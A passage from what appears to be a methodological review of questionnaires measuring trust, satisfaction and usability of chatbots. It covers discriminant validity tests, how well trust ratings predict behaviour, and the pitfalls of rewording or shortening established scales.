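Researchers can recover some of this by borrowing from the diary studies. After the chat, they can ask people to point to the most frustrating moment in the transcript, rate it, say what they were trying to do and estimate how long the problem held them up. Asking during the chat would rely less on memory, but a question every two minutes would interrupt people and could itself frustrate them.

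## Whether the scores measure different things and predict behaviour

After a good chat, people tend to report that they trusted the chatbot, were satisfied with it, found it easy to use and felt that someone was there. These four ratings may measure different things, or they may all reflect one favourable opinion. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for assuming that scales measure different things because they have different names, and "jingle fallacy" for assuming that scales measure the same thing because they share a name.

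The jangle error is assuming that two scales measure different things because they have different names. For example, a designer might report that a new greeting improved both warmth and rapport, although the two scales contain nearly the same statements. The jingle error is treating different things as the same because they share a name. It can make two studies of "trust" seem to contradict each other when one measured confidence in a machine's accuracy and the other measured faith in its makers' intentions.

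### Why scores rise and fall together

Two scores can correlate strongly even when they measure different qualities. One cause is the halo effect, in which a general good or bad impression affects every rating. For example, a woman who has just found a cheap phone contract with a chatbot's help may rate it highly for protecting her data, although she learned nothing in the chat about how the company stores it.

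*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how one impression might affect several ratings. In an online simulation, 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser. For about half of them, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. Depending on the group, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Everyone got a valid schedule in the end and then rated the adviser on several measures. The averages below come from the groups without AI, and the last column covers all the groups.

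| Rating of the adviser | No error | Error | Share of variation the error explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 6.38 | 5.37 | 13% |
| Integrity (1–7) | 6.08 | 5.52 | 6% |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 5.77 | 5.37 | 4% |
| Overall trustworthiness (1–100) | 84.6 | 63.9 | 12% |
| Willingness to use the adviser again (1–7) | 6.36 | 4.39 | 15% |

Overlooking a rule is evidence of poor expertise, but participants also rated the adviser lower for honesty, fairness and concern for others. A halo effect would produce this pattern, and so would a sensible inference that a careless adviser doesn't care much about students. The benevolence ratings also include a scale from "irresponsible" to "responsible", on which missing a rule could justify a lower score. Participants did partly distinguish between these qualities, since the error explained about three times as much of the variation in expertise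 ratings as in benevolence ratings.

The drop in trust was also mostly limited to the adviser. The 109 people in the groups with AI rated the assistant separately, and their trust in it did not differ significantly whether or not it had caught an error. A single question about trust in "the service" would have combined a clear drop for the adviser with no clear change for the AI.

Scores also overlap when people answer every scale in the same sitting and the same seven-point format, because their answering habits affect all the scores. Suppose trust and satisfaction really correlate at .50, and a fifth of the variation in each score comes from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. The scores will then correlate at .8 × .50 + .2 = .60. If trust and satisfaction were unrelated, the scores would still correlate at .20.

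Researchers can reduce the effect of answering habits by changing the format or collecting one of the scores on another day. A halo effect is harder to remove, because it is part of the user's opinion and may influence what she does next.

### A test of distinctness

Random errors in the answers make correlations look weaker, so two short, unreliable scales can seem distinct even if they measure the same thing. *The Software Infrastructure Attitude Scale (SIAS)* (2025), a questionnaire for software professionals, uses a definition of discriminant validity that requires the correlation to be low enough after correcting for measurement error.

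The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) makes this correction by comparing correlations between scales with correlations within them:

HTMT = average correlation between items from different scales / √(average correlation within scale A × average correlation within scale B)

Suppose a questionnaire has three trust items that correlate at .64 on average and three satisfaction items that correlate at .81. The ratio's denominator is √(.64 × .81) = .72. If the nine pairings of a trust item with a satisfaction item correlate at .54 on average, the ratio is .54 / .72 = .75. If they correlate at .68, the ratio is .94, which means that items from different scales are nearly as closely related as items from the same scale typically are.

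Researchers usually want a ratio below .85 or .90. *Exploring Individual Factors in the Adoption of LLMs* (2025), for example, describes values below .85 as excellent, values from .85 to .90 as acceptable and values above .90 as insufficient. These cut-offs are conventions, like those for model fit in the first section.

An older test uses average variance extracted (AVE), the share of the variation in a scale's items that its factor explains. Researchers calculate it by squaring the items' loadings and averaging the results, so loadings of .9, .8 and .7 give (.81 + .64 + .49) / 3 = .65. Two factors count as distinct if each one's AVE is higher than the square of the correlation between them. If both AVEs are .65, the factors pass with a correlation of .70 (squared, .49) but fail with a correlation of .85 (squared, .72).

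#### Benevolence and integrity

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, applied the AVE test to an 11-item trust scale by Choung and colleagues. They told 403 American adults that a new chatbot was either American and named "DiscoveryAI" or Chinese and named "ZhengheAI". Participants rated their trust in it and then debated with it for three rounds. Both versions were GPT-4o.

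When the researchers treated competence, benevolence and integrity as three factors, benevolence and integrity correlated at .966. The two factors therefore shared about 93% of their variance, more than either shared on average with its own items (the average variance extracted was about .66 for benevolence and .81 for integrity). The researchers therefore merged them into "human-like trust", and the two-factor model fitted about as well as the three-factor one (CFI .955 against .957).

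Benevolence and integrity may have merged because participants had read only a short description of a chatbot they had never used, which gave them little evidence that it was kind but dishonest or honest but unkind. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant built into an online platform, the same two qualities correlated at only .617 and passed both tests. In the Chinese study by Lai and colleagues, integrity merged with competence instead. How people divide up trustworthiness seems to depend on the system, what they know about it and which items researchers choose.

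Liu and colleagues' experiment also gives better evidence than a low correlation that human-like trust differs from competence, which they call functionality trust. Participants reported slightly but significantly less human-like trust in the "Chinese" chatbot than in the "American" one (*d* = 0.26), while the difference in functionality trust was almost exactly zero. They rated both kinds of trust in the same format a moment apart, so a pure halo effect or answering habit should have shifted both scores.

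### Can people tell the four notions apart?

Several recent studies report HTMT ratios for chatbots and similar systems. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) is about AI translation, and *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) tests a theory of why students adopt chatbots. The table also includes *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* and the study of emotional support discussed in the section on social presence.

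| Study | Pair | HTMT |
|---|---|---|
| *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* | Ability and anthropomorphism | .27 |
| *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* | Benevolence and anthropomorphism | .49 |
| *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* | Ability and integrity | .68 |
| *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* | Trust and ease of use | .68 |
| *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* | Trust and intention to use | .76 |
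| *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* | Trust and privacy or security | .82 |
| *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* | Trust and anthropomorphism | .87 |
| *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* | Trust and usefulness | .90 |

The students barely distinguished trusting a chatbot from finding it useful. The exact ratio was .904, just over the more lenient limit. The AVE test did not detect this overlap, probably because it used correlations between scores without correcting for measurement error.

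In the translation study, by contrast, trust and anthropomorphism pass the HTMT test but may fail the AVE test. Their HTMT ratio is .87, under the .90 limit. But if the two factors correlate at about .87, they share some 76% of their variation, which is more than the 61% that the anthropomorphism factor explained in its own items. The researchers also showed that their model fitted significantly worse when they fixed the correlation at exactly 1, but this is a weak standard, because in a large enough sample a correlation of .95 would meet it too.

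Other studies find little relationship between trust and human-likeness. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students and found that their overall trust was most closely related to the chatbot's perceived expertise and not significantly related to its human-likeness. Differences in the questionnaire items may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In the platform study, anthropomorphism was more closely related to benevolence than to ability, so a trust scale with many items about kindness will probably overlap with human-likeness more than a scale about accuracy will.

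Satisfaction seems to be separable from positive feelings. *Positive Affect and Academic Skill Development Through ChatGPT in Higher Education* measured students' satisfaction, positive feelings and attitude towards ChatGPT, and every ratio was below .77. Social presence and trust can also be separable, since they passed the AVE test in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a study of flattering chatbots. *Relational intelligence in AI chatbots* measured trust, engagement, emotional connection and social presence in one survey.

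Ratios for trust against satisfaction are harder to find, and frustration is usually missing. Several scales in the previous section score frustration as low usability, so researchers can't use those scores to test whether frustration differs from low usability.

### Different scales with the same name

The jingle fallacy matters most for trust, because so many questionnaires are meant to measure it. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compares the Jian scale with one that Chancey and colleagues published in 2017. Chancey's team adapted an older questionnaire to fit Lee and See's division of trustworthiness into performance, process and purpose.

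The researchers pooled four flight-simulator experiments in which 129 students worked with an automatic alarm that sometimes made mistakes. Many students filled in the questionnaires more than once, so the researchers used a multilevel analysis, which separates differences between people from changes in one person's answers. The two scales were "only weakly related". The Jian scale's trust items predicted all three parts of Chancey's scale, with small to medium effects, but its distrust items predicted none of them.

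The choice of questionnaire can change the outcome of an experiment. In one of the four, students who did three tasks at once reported more trust on the Jian scale than students who did two, but Chancey's scale showed no such difference. In another, a heavier workload lowered trust on Chancey's scale but not on the Jian scale.

A sample of 129 is small for such a complex model, so the exact strength of the relationship is uncertain. Comparing overall scores also puts the Jian scale at a disadvantage, because its overall factor combined trust with distrust, which the analysis found to be only loosely related. Comparing only the Jian trust items with Chancey's scale is fairer, but even there the overlap was modest. Hoffman's scale, which takes some of its items from the Jian scale, correlated with the Jian trust items at .93, so close agreement between trust scales can reflect shared questions.

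#### Comparing the wording

Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring trust*, compared questionnaires by their wording, without collecting any answers. They gathered 626 items from 46 questionnaires about trust in automation, other people and online shops. They used GloVe, which represents each word as a list of 100 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. They averaged the numbers for the words in each item, giving more weight to distinctive words, and plotted the items on a two-dimensional map.

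Questionnaires about people tended to use words such as "honest" and "cheat", while those about automation tended to use words such as "reliable" and "perform". The items in some scales were spread widely across the map. Those in a much-cited scale by Gefen and colleagues were close together, because they are all about what customers have learned from past experience with an online shop.

The questionnaires also differ in the kind of trust they measure. Every item in Julian Rotter's 1967 scale is about a general tendency to trust other people, while every item in a scale by Evans and Revelle is about trust based on experience. Someone who rarely trusts strangers but has found one chatbot dependable for a year could score low on a scale of general trust and high on a scale of trust based on experience.

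The map can't show whether two items measure the same thing, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts. "Honest" and "cheat", for example, are in the same region. The map is useful for choosing a questionnaire that covers the right topics, but checking whether two scales agree requires people's answers to both.

### Saying and doing

To test whether the scores predict what people do, many studies measure only a stated intention, such as whether someone would use the chatbot again. Others observe reliance directly, for example by recording whether people accept a recommendation without checking it.

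Trust usually predicts stated intentions, but sometimes only weakly. It predicted them in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, described in the first section. In *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025), it explained only 13% of the variation in willingness to use a chatbot. Someone may trust a chatbot but not want to discuss their anxiety with it, or may not need help.

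Trust and intention scores come from the same questionnaire, so answering habits can strengthen the relationship between them. Some studies also count intention as part of trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, for example, treats the intention to keep using the chatbot as one dimension of trust, so its total trust score would correlate with that intention partly because the score includes it.

Kim and colleagues describe willingness to use the adviser again as a proxy for behaviour, and it fell along with the trust ratings. But participants followed a fixed sequence of screens and could not refuse the advice or look for another adviser, so the result shows only that they said they were less willing to return to an adviser who had made a mistake. Their average answer after the mistake was still slightly above the middle of the scale, and a three-week wait for another adviser might have made them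 more willing.

#### Experiments that observed behaviour

*PaperTrail* (2026) compared two interfaces for answering questions about research papers with a language model. The new interface showed which claims in an answer had evidence behind them. The researchers measured reliance by how little participants edited the model's text. With the ordinary interface, trust and reliance correlated at .57, which is fairly strong for an attitude and a behaviour. With the new interface, the correlation was not significant.

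One explanation is that people who can see the evidence don't have to rely on trust alone. The researchers suspect that people also responded to lower trust in different ways, which would make the relationship harder to detect. Editing is an imperfect measure of trust, since people may rewrite a paragraph they believe because they dislike its style, or leave one they doubt because they are in a hurry.

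In a driving simulator study, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) found that subjective and objective measures of trust diverged (*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*).

As evidence of behaviour, people's own reports fall between intentions and observations. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) surveyed 116 people who used both their university's chatbot and ChatGPT. Trust in the university's chatbot had almost no correlation (−.06) with how careful people said they were about hallucinations. But both scales had low reliability, with an alpha of .40 for caution and .59 for trust. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this and gives −.06 / √(.40 × .59) = −.12. The same correction changes the published confidence interval to about −.49 to .27. The survey is therefore compatible with either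 no relationship or a moderate one, and provides little evidence about whether trusting people are careless.

#### Trust in AI search

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults the text of Google's AI search summaries for nine queries, on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. One group saw the text presented as an ordinary search result, and the other groups saw it as AI output, either plain or with an added feature such as links to sources.

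After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The researchers reversed the bias ratings and averaged all five into a "trust" score. These questions come from research on message credibility. Because participants judged a single answer each time and had nothing at stake, the score measures something narrower than trust as Lee and See define it.

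Answers with links scored 0.091 points higher than answers without them. This difference is less than a tenth of the typical spread of the ratings, and the researchers could detect it only because the sample was large. Colour-coded warnings about uncertain statements had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.157 points.

The links raised trust even when some of them were wrong. Answers in which the researchers had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one scored only 0.021 points lower than answers with valid links, which is not a significant difference. The text of the answers stayed the same, so the experiment shows that people overlooked bad sources but doesn't show that links made them believe false statements. Most participants probably never opened the links, since people who had them made only about a third of a click more per page than people who didn't.

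Li and Aral write that "Trust also predicts behavior", because people who gave higher trust ratings clicked more and spent less time on the page. The relationships are statistically significant but extremely weak. The published equations predict that someone who gave the highest possible trust rating would spend about 49 seconds on a page, and someone who gave the lowest would spend about 55. Trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time and about 0.1% in clicks.

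The clicks are also a poor measure of reliance. Each page included six statements to rate, so most of the eight or so clicks per page probably came from filling in the questionnaire and moving on. Only one of the five AI groups, with 785 of the 4,085 people, had source links to click. The experiment provides good evidence about what changes credibility ratings, but almost no evidence about whether those ratings predict reliance.

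#### Trust and persuasion

Liu and colleagues measured a different consequence of trust, a change of opinion. The chatbot argued against each participant's view on either government surveillance or social media. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose about as much with the "Chinese" chatbot as with the "American" one, although people had reported less human-like trust in the "Chinese" one.

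Within the four groups, the trust scores predicted opinion change inconsistently. Among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, higher functionality trust predicted more opinion change and higher human-like trust predicted less. Among people who discussed social media with the "American" one, neither score predicted it. With about 100 people in each group, some of these results could be due to chance.

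Participants rated their trust before the conversation, based on a short description. After three rounds of debate, they had much better evidence, and their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity did not differ significantly between the two labels. The early trust ratings may have been accurate at the time but out of date once the chatbot had made its arguments.

### Does a weak link count against the scales?

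Designers usually measure trust because they want to know whether people will accept wrong answers or ignore right ones. A score that predicts neither does not serve that purpose, even if it is highly reliable and its factors are distinct. Instead of using a questionnaire, designers could count how often people check the answers.

Alsaid and colleagues defend questionnaires because they see trust as an attitude rather than a behaviour. In the theory they draw on, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, with other influences at each step. People may also rely on a system they don't trust, so Alsaid and colleagues consider asking them more direct than observing what they do.

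Trust and behaviour are distinct, but if researchers use that distinction to dismiss every weak link between trust ratings and behaviour, no such result can count against the scales. If trust influences behaviour, the two should be related in at least some situations. Kohn and colleagues point out that people find it hard to estimate their own trust precisely, so the ratings may be wrong. Comparing one questionnaire with another can't rule out that both measure a vague good impression.

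Trust scores should predict behaviour best when people are free to ignore the system, a mistake would harm them, and checking is difficult. The relationship should weaken when checking is easy, as it did in *PaperTrail*. The questions and the behaviour also need to concern the same thing. A score for trust in chatbots generally is unlikely to predict whether someone accepts one answer about phone contracts.

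In Chancey's 2017 experiment, false alarms lowered people's trust, and this in turn reduced how often they responded when an alarm sounded. Trust did not explain how far they relied on the system when it was silent. Researchers who recorded only one of these behaviours could have concluded either that the trust scale predicts behaviour or that it doesn't, depending on which one they recorded.

Researchers also need to observe many decisions from each person, because distraction or luck can easily change a single decision, just as it can change the answer to a single questionnaire item. If a trust scale has a reliability of .90 and one decision has a reliability of .25, random error alone limits the correlation between them to about √(.90 × .25) = .47, even if trust completely determines how people tend to act. By the formula for alpha in the first section, twenty such decisions together have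 a reliability of .87, which raises the limit to about .88. If trust scores failed to predict behaviour over twenty decisions with real stakes and no easy way to check, that would be much stronger evidence against the scales than the clicks in the search experiment.

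## What changes when a scale is adapted to chatbots

Most questionnaires used with chatbots were written for something else, so researchers edit them. They replace "the system" with "the chatbot", drop statements that don't seem to apply, or translate the text. The evidence for the original scale's validity applies to the edited version only if the edited statements mean the same thing to respondents as the originals did.

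### How often researchers change the questions

Vereschak and colleagues (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, examined 83 papers on people who make decisions with advice from AI. Of the 32 that used a questionnaire with several questions, 19 (59%) altered the original. Some changed words, for example from "system" to "decision aid", and eight cut questions. Eight did not explain what they changed, and none validated the altered version. If these 32 papers are typical, the share of all such papers that alter the questionnaire could be from about 42% to 75%.

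Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, reviewed 128 of the most-cited studies of trust in AI. In 35 of them (27%), the researchers wrote their own questions. Another 74 used standardised questionnaires. The Jian scale was the most common of these, but only 17 studies used it. The others drew on 51 different sources, few of which appeared in more than two studies.

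Newer reviews describe similar variety. *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025) found inconsistent definitions and measures across 40 articles. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026), a thesis at the University of Padua, reviewed 63 studies published between 2023 and 2026 and sorted 263 questionnaire items by topic. If Akyurt counted each study's items separately, the studies used about four items on average, a third as many as the Jian scale. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) covers only the Jian scale and warns that it is easy to "violate a validated survey measure by altering components".

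### Replacing "the system"

It makes sense to replace "the system" in a chatbot study, because someone who has just used a chatbot in a banking app could take it to mean the chatbot, the app or the bank. But the replacement term has its own associations.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested how much the label given to a system affects how people rate it. In the first of two experiments, 397 people each rated one of ten labels without any description of what the system did. Average familiarity was 2.98 out of 5 for "artificial intelligence", 3.46 for "automated system" and 3.80 for "computer program". The labels explained 44% of the variation in familiarity ratings and 18% of the variation in how competent people thought the system was. The Jian scale includes the item "I am familiar with the system", so changing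 "the system" to "the AI" could lower the rating on that item for the same chatbot.

In the second experiment, 622 people read a story about an employee. In one version, a system judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. In the other, it told him which machine part to check. Within each version, only the label for the system varied, and some people read about a human manager instead. The table gives the average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, to a question about how much people trusted the decision-maker to do the task well.

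| Label | Judging Chris's performance | Assigning his work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager (human) | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the system judged Chris's performance, the label "artificial intelligence" scored 1.19 points lower than "sophisticated statistical model", a large difference (*d* of about 1.0). For comparison, making the phone assistant in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* incompetent lowered trust on the full Jian scale by a *d* of 1.6. The gap between "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" was smaller (*d* of about 0.5). Researchers can't correct for the label by adding a fixed amount, because "sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted of the six system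 labels for one task and the least trusted for the other.

The choice of label could also have changed a conclusion about trust. The stories came from an earlier study, which found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm when the task was assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". With the other four labels, including "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager.

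The effect may be smaller in a real chatbot study, because the participants in this experiment knew almost nothing about the system except its label, whereas someone who has chatted with a bot for ten minutes has more to judge it by. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so "artificial intelligence" probably brings different things to mind now. And because Langer and colleagues changed the label in both the story and the question, the results don't show what happens when only the questionnaire's wording changes.

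The labels had no significant effect on a seven-item scale about whether the procedure was just. Langer and colleagues suggest that differences between items may cancel out in a longer scale. But those seven items are a poor test of that idea because they refer to "those procedures" and never repeat the label, whereas the Jian scale would repeat the new label in nearly every statement.

A product name brings in even more associations, including its maker's reputation and people's past uses of the product. It is usually safest to use the name participants saw on the screen, and to use it the same way in every group.

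Changing the label can also change the meaning of the words around it. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) suggest that "integrity" may mean soundness in a machine and moral virtue in a person. Their evidence is the diagram in the Jian study whose caption probably belongs to another diagram, so it doesn't settle the matter. The suggestion is still plausible, since engineers speak of the integrity of a bridge. A respondent might rate "The system has integrity" high because the software never crashes, but rate "The chatbot has integrity" low because it flatters her.

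### Dropping items and mixing scales

Researchers often drop items because the items seem irrelevant or the questionnaire is too long. This changes what the average covers and gives the remaining items more weight, but alpha seldom reveals the change. Razin and Feigh note that the Jian scale's alpha has stayed above .85 even when researchers greatly changed the number of items. They add that when a questionnaire has too few items on a quality such as benevolence, those items often merge with other kinds of trust. Dropping items can therefore make people seem to distinguish fewer kinds of trust than they do.

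Combining items from several scales has a similar problem, because evidence that each scale is valid doesn't show that the mixture is. Three of the papers that Vereschak and colleagues examined built a new questionnaire this way. The combined score may partly measure something other than what its name suggests. In the Emma and XRO23 study, two-fifths of the "social presence" score measured social support.

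Three chatbot studies that used the Bot Usability Scale (BUS) show how much a study can still claim after such changes.

#### Five items out of eleven

In *Talk2X*, Krupp, Hevesi and colleagues (2025) asked 108 people to find information on a research website, either by browsing or by asking a chatbot. The chatbot group rated five of the 11 statements in the BUS-11, because the researchers considered the other six inapplicable. Omitting the two items about finding the chatbot and detecting its function is reasonable, since the experiment gave people the chatbot to use. It is less clear why the researchers omitted the items about whether the chatbot kept track of context, gave the right amount of information and wrote understandable answers.

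Speed is one of 11 items on the full scale but one of five on the shortened one. A chatbot that people rated 5 for speed and 3 for everything else would average 3.18 on the full scale and 3.40 on the shortened one. The five-item average is therefore not a BUS-11 score and isn't comparable with published ones.

The study's main claim, that the chatbot was easier to use than the website, doesn't depend on those five items. Krupp and colleagues randomly assigned people to use either the chatbot or the website. Both groups answered UMUX-LITE and two items from a website questionnaire, with the same wording except for "this website" or "this chatbot". The chatbot group also finished faster and gave more correct answers.

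#### No accessibility or privacy items

In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, seven people used a chatbot to search for laptops and then rated eight of the BUS-11 items. The researchers left out the accessibility and privacy items as not applicable. The average rating was 4.36 out of 5.

Leaving out the accessibility items makes sense because a moderator had taken people to the chatbot. But the privacy item, which asks whether the chatbot tells users about privacy issues, could apply to a shopping assistant that people type or talk to. Including it might have lowered the average. If all seven participants had rated it 2, the nine-item average would have been 4.10.

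The study still supports a modest claim about this chatbot's weaknesses. The two lowest-rated items within the conversation-quality factor were about giving only the information needed (3.57) and keeping track of context (4.14). The recorded sessions agree with these ratings: participants asked for more tailored responses, and the chatbot sometimes lost track of laptops it had just listed. The average of 4.36 is little help in judging whether this chatbot is better than others, and the study uses it only descriptively.

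#### Ten questions inspired by the scale

In *LLM-based Conversational AI Therapist for Daily Functioning Screening and Psychotherapeutic Intervention*, Nie, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested a therapy chatbot called CaiTI with 20 people for two weeks. They wrote ten questions "taking BUS-15 into account" (BUS-15 is the longer version of the scale). Three of the questions clearly cover BUS topics: whether the chatbot's functions were easy to detect, whether it understood the user and how quickly it responded. Others ask whether people liked CaiTI, would keep using it or would recommend it.

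The wording also creates new problems. The question "Do you think CaiTI can understand you and chat with you naturally?" asks about two things at once. Participants answered this and other yes-or-no questions on a scale from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("excellent").

The averages were between 4.2 and 4.85 on both the first and last day, which supports the claim that these 20 people liked the chatbot and still liked it after two weeks, but the evidence for the BUS's validity doesn't carry over to this study. Small changes between the two days mean little. With 20 people, one person moving by one point changes an average by 0.05, so the rise in general liking from 4.3 to 4.45 is three points in total. The rating of the interface fell from 4.6 to 4.2, or eight points in total, which gives the designers more reason to investigate.

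### Changing the answer scale or the language

Answers on the Jian scale run from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), so they measure an amount. If a researcher relabels the ends "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", they measure agreement instead. A user who is slightly wary of a chatbot might rate "I am wary of the system" 2 or 3 on the original scale but 5 on the new one, because she agrees that she is wary. Her distrust score would be higher even though her feelings were the same. Reducing the seven points to five also removes distinctions, for example between people who would have chosen 6 and those who would have chosen 7. Converting the numbers afterwards can't recover what people would have answered on the original scale.

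Translation can turn different questions into nearly the same one. The short form of the Jian scale has separate items on confidence, reliability and trust. In Latin American Spanish, natural translations are *Tengo confianza en el sistema*, *El sistema es confiable* and *Puedo confiar en el sistema*. All three use words from the same root, so people may answer them alike partly because they sound alike, which would raise Cronbach's alpha.

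Many researchers check a translation by asking a second translator to put it back into English without seeing the original. This catches obvious errors, but it would miss the problem here because each sentence would come back correctly. Interviews with Spanish speakers would be more likely to reveal it.

Translators may also change the scoring. Benk and colleagues point out that the German version of the Jian scale comes with advice to score trust and distrust separately, whereas the original treats them as opposites. A German team and an American team could therefore ask the same 12 questions and publish scores that readers can't compare.

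### Rating someone else's conversation

Changing what people rate can change what a scale measures, even if the wording stays the same. The largest tests of the Jian scale with chatbots used videos and written descriptions, and participants had never talked to the chatbots they rated. To rate "I can trust the system," they had to imagine needing the chatbot.

Videos have the advantage that everyone rates the same conversation. When people talk to a chatbot themselves, one may ask easy questions and another hard ones, so their ratings differ for reasons unrelated to the scale. Videos are therefore useful for testing whether ratings on a scale differ between a good chatbot and a bad one.

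Studies in which people only watch a chatbot conversation are less useful for measuring trust in the chatbot, because the viewer usually has nothing to lose. Even simulated danger can fail to convince people. Vereschak and colleagues cite a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated only 1.5 out of 7 for credibility.

Experience can also change how the items relate to each other. Razin and Feigh describe a trust questionnaire that Gefen and colleagues developed with experienced online shoppers. When other researchers repeated much of this work with new users, the factors were less distinct and a different model best explained the relationships between them. First-time and long-term users of a chatbot might differ in the same way.

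### Adapting one item from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to use the Jian scale with 14-year-olds who have used a homework chatbot. One item is "The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome".

The researcher first needs to know what the item is supposed to measure. The HRI Scale Database reviewers note that Jian and colleagues did not explain how they turned words into statements, but this item is based on the words "harm" and "cruel". It therefore seems to be about expecting damage, perhaps with a suggestion of ill will. The researcher can check several versions against that meaning.

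| Version | What it would measure | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "The homework chatbot's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome" | Expected harm | Many 14-year-olds won't know "injurious", and "actions" is unclear for a program that only writes answers |
| "The homework chatbot's answers will be wrong" | Accuracy | Overlaps with the item on reliability |
| "Using the homework chatbot could cause me problems" | Any risk | Almost anyone can agree that something "could" happen |
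| "Using the homework chatbot will harm me" | Expected harm to the user | Leaves out harm to others, and pupils may imagine different kinds of harm |

The last version is the closest to the original in plain language. The researcher could ask a few teachers and trust researchers what each version measures, without telling them what the item is meant to measure.

**Interviewing pupils.** Next, the researcher asks about eight pupils to read the item aloud, put it in their own words and explain how they chose a number. This reveals problems with the questionnaire, unlike the think-aloud sessions in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, which revealed problems with a chatbot as people used it.

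Suppose that, when rating whether a chatbot could harm them, four pupils think of bad marks, two of a teacher accusing them of cheating, and one of a computer virus. The eighth chooses 6 because the chatbot's answers are so good that she no longer learns anything. Her rating will count as distrust, although she trusts the answers completely. The researcher could add an instruction such as "Think about whether the chatbot itself would do something bad to you", ask about learning in a separate question, and interview a few more pupils to see whether these changes work.

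About 40 pupils then pilot the questionnaire by using the chatbot for real homework and answering all 12 items. The researcher looks for items that pupils skip or that almost everyone answers alike. If 36 of the 40 choose 1 for the harm item, it does little to distinguish between pupils.

A larger pilot could also randomly give half the pupils the original wording and half the new one. If answers have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, the researcher needs around 110 pupils in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between the averages. Similar averages would be reassuring, although two questions can have the same average and different meanings.

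**Testing the factors.** With a few hundred new pupils, the researcher can use confirmatory factor analysis to check whether the harm item still belongs with the other distrust items. If the item's loading is .70, the distrust factor explains 49% of the variation in answers to it. If the loading is .30, the factor explains only 9%, and the item is probably measuring something else, such as worry about learning less. The researcher could also give some pupils a version of the chatbot that explains things wrongly and check whether they report more distrust than the other pupils.

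The paper should print the original and final wording of every item side by side, with the reason for each change. It should also describe the answer labels, the order of the items and what pupils had done before answering. Publishing the distrust score with and without the reworded harm item shows readers how much that item changes the score. For example, a pupil who rates the harm item 6 and the other four distrust items 2, 2, 3 and 3 has an average of 3.2 with the harm item and 2.5 without it.

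A small team that cannot recruit hundreds of pupils can still do the interviews, which take only a few days and are the step most likely to catch a misunderstanding like that of the girl who no longer learns anything. Instead of testing the factors, the team can publish the individual answers, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend for small samples.

### The original wording or a better fit

The main argument for using a scale exactly as published is that other researchers have already tested it and new results can be compared with theirs. Each new version makes those earlier tests and results less applicable, and the 51 sources that Benk and colleagues counted show how quickly versions accumulate.

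But keeping a scale's wording doesn't guarantee that people will understand it the same way. A 14-year-old who guesses what "injurious" means is answering a different question from the one adults answered. Using a scale unchanged also keeps any faults it has, such as the skew towards positive ratings that Gutzwiller and colleagues found in the Jian scale.

The best reason to change a scale is that interviews show people misunderstand an item. There is little reason to drop items because they seem irrelevant, since they take only a few seconds to answer and anyone can leave them out of the analysis later. A "does not apply" option would also show whether participants agree that an item is irrelevant. If the scale misses something important, such as whether a homework chatbot helps pupils learn, the researcher can add questions and score them separately, which leaves the original score intact.

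Like the Jian scale's skew, new wording matters more when a researcher compares an average with one from an earlier paper than when two groups answer the same questions. A single changed word could produce the whole difference between the two papers' averages.

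## When scores from different experiments can be compared

Two papers can use the same questions and still produce averages that can't be compared. If chatbot A scored 5.1 out of 7 for trust in one paper and chatbot B scored 4.5 in another, people don't necessarily trust A more.

Chance alone could explain the 0.6-point difference if the studies were small. With 25 participants in each and a typical standard deviation of 1.3 points, the margin of error is about 0.7 points. With 200 in each, it is about 0.25, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

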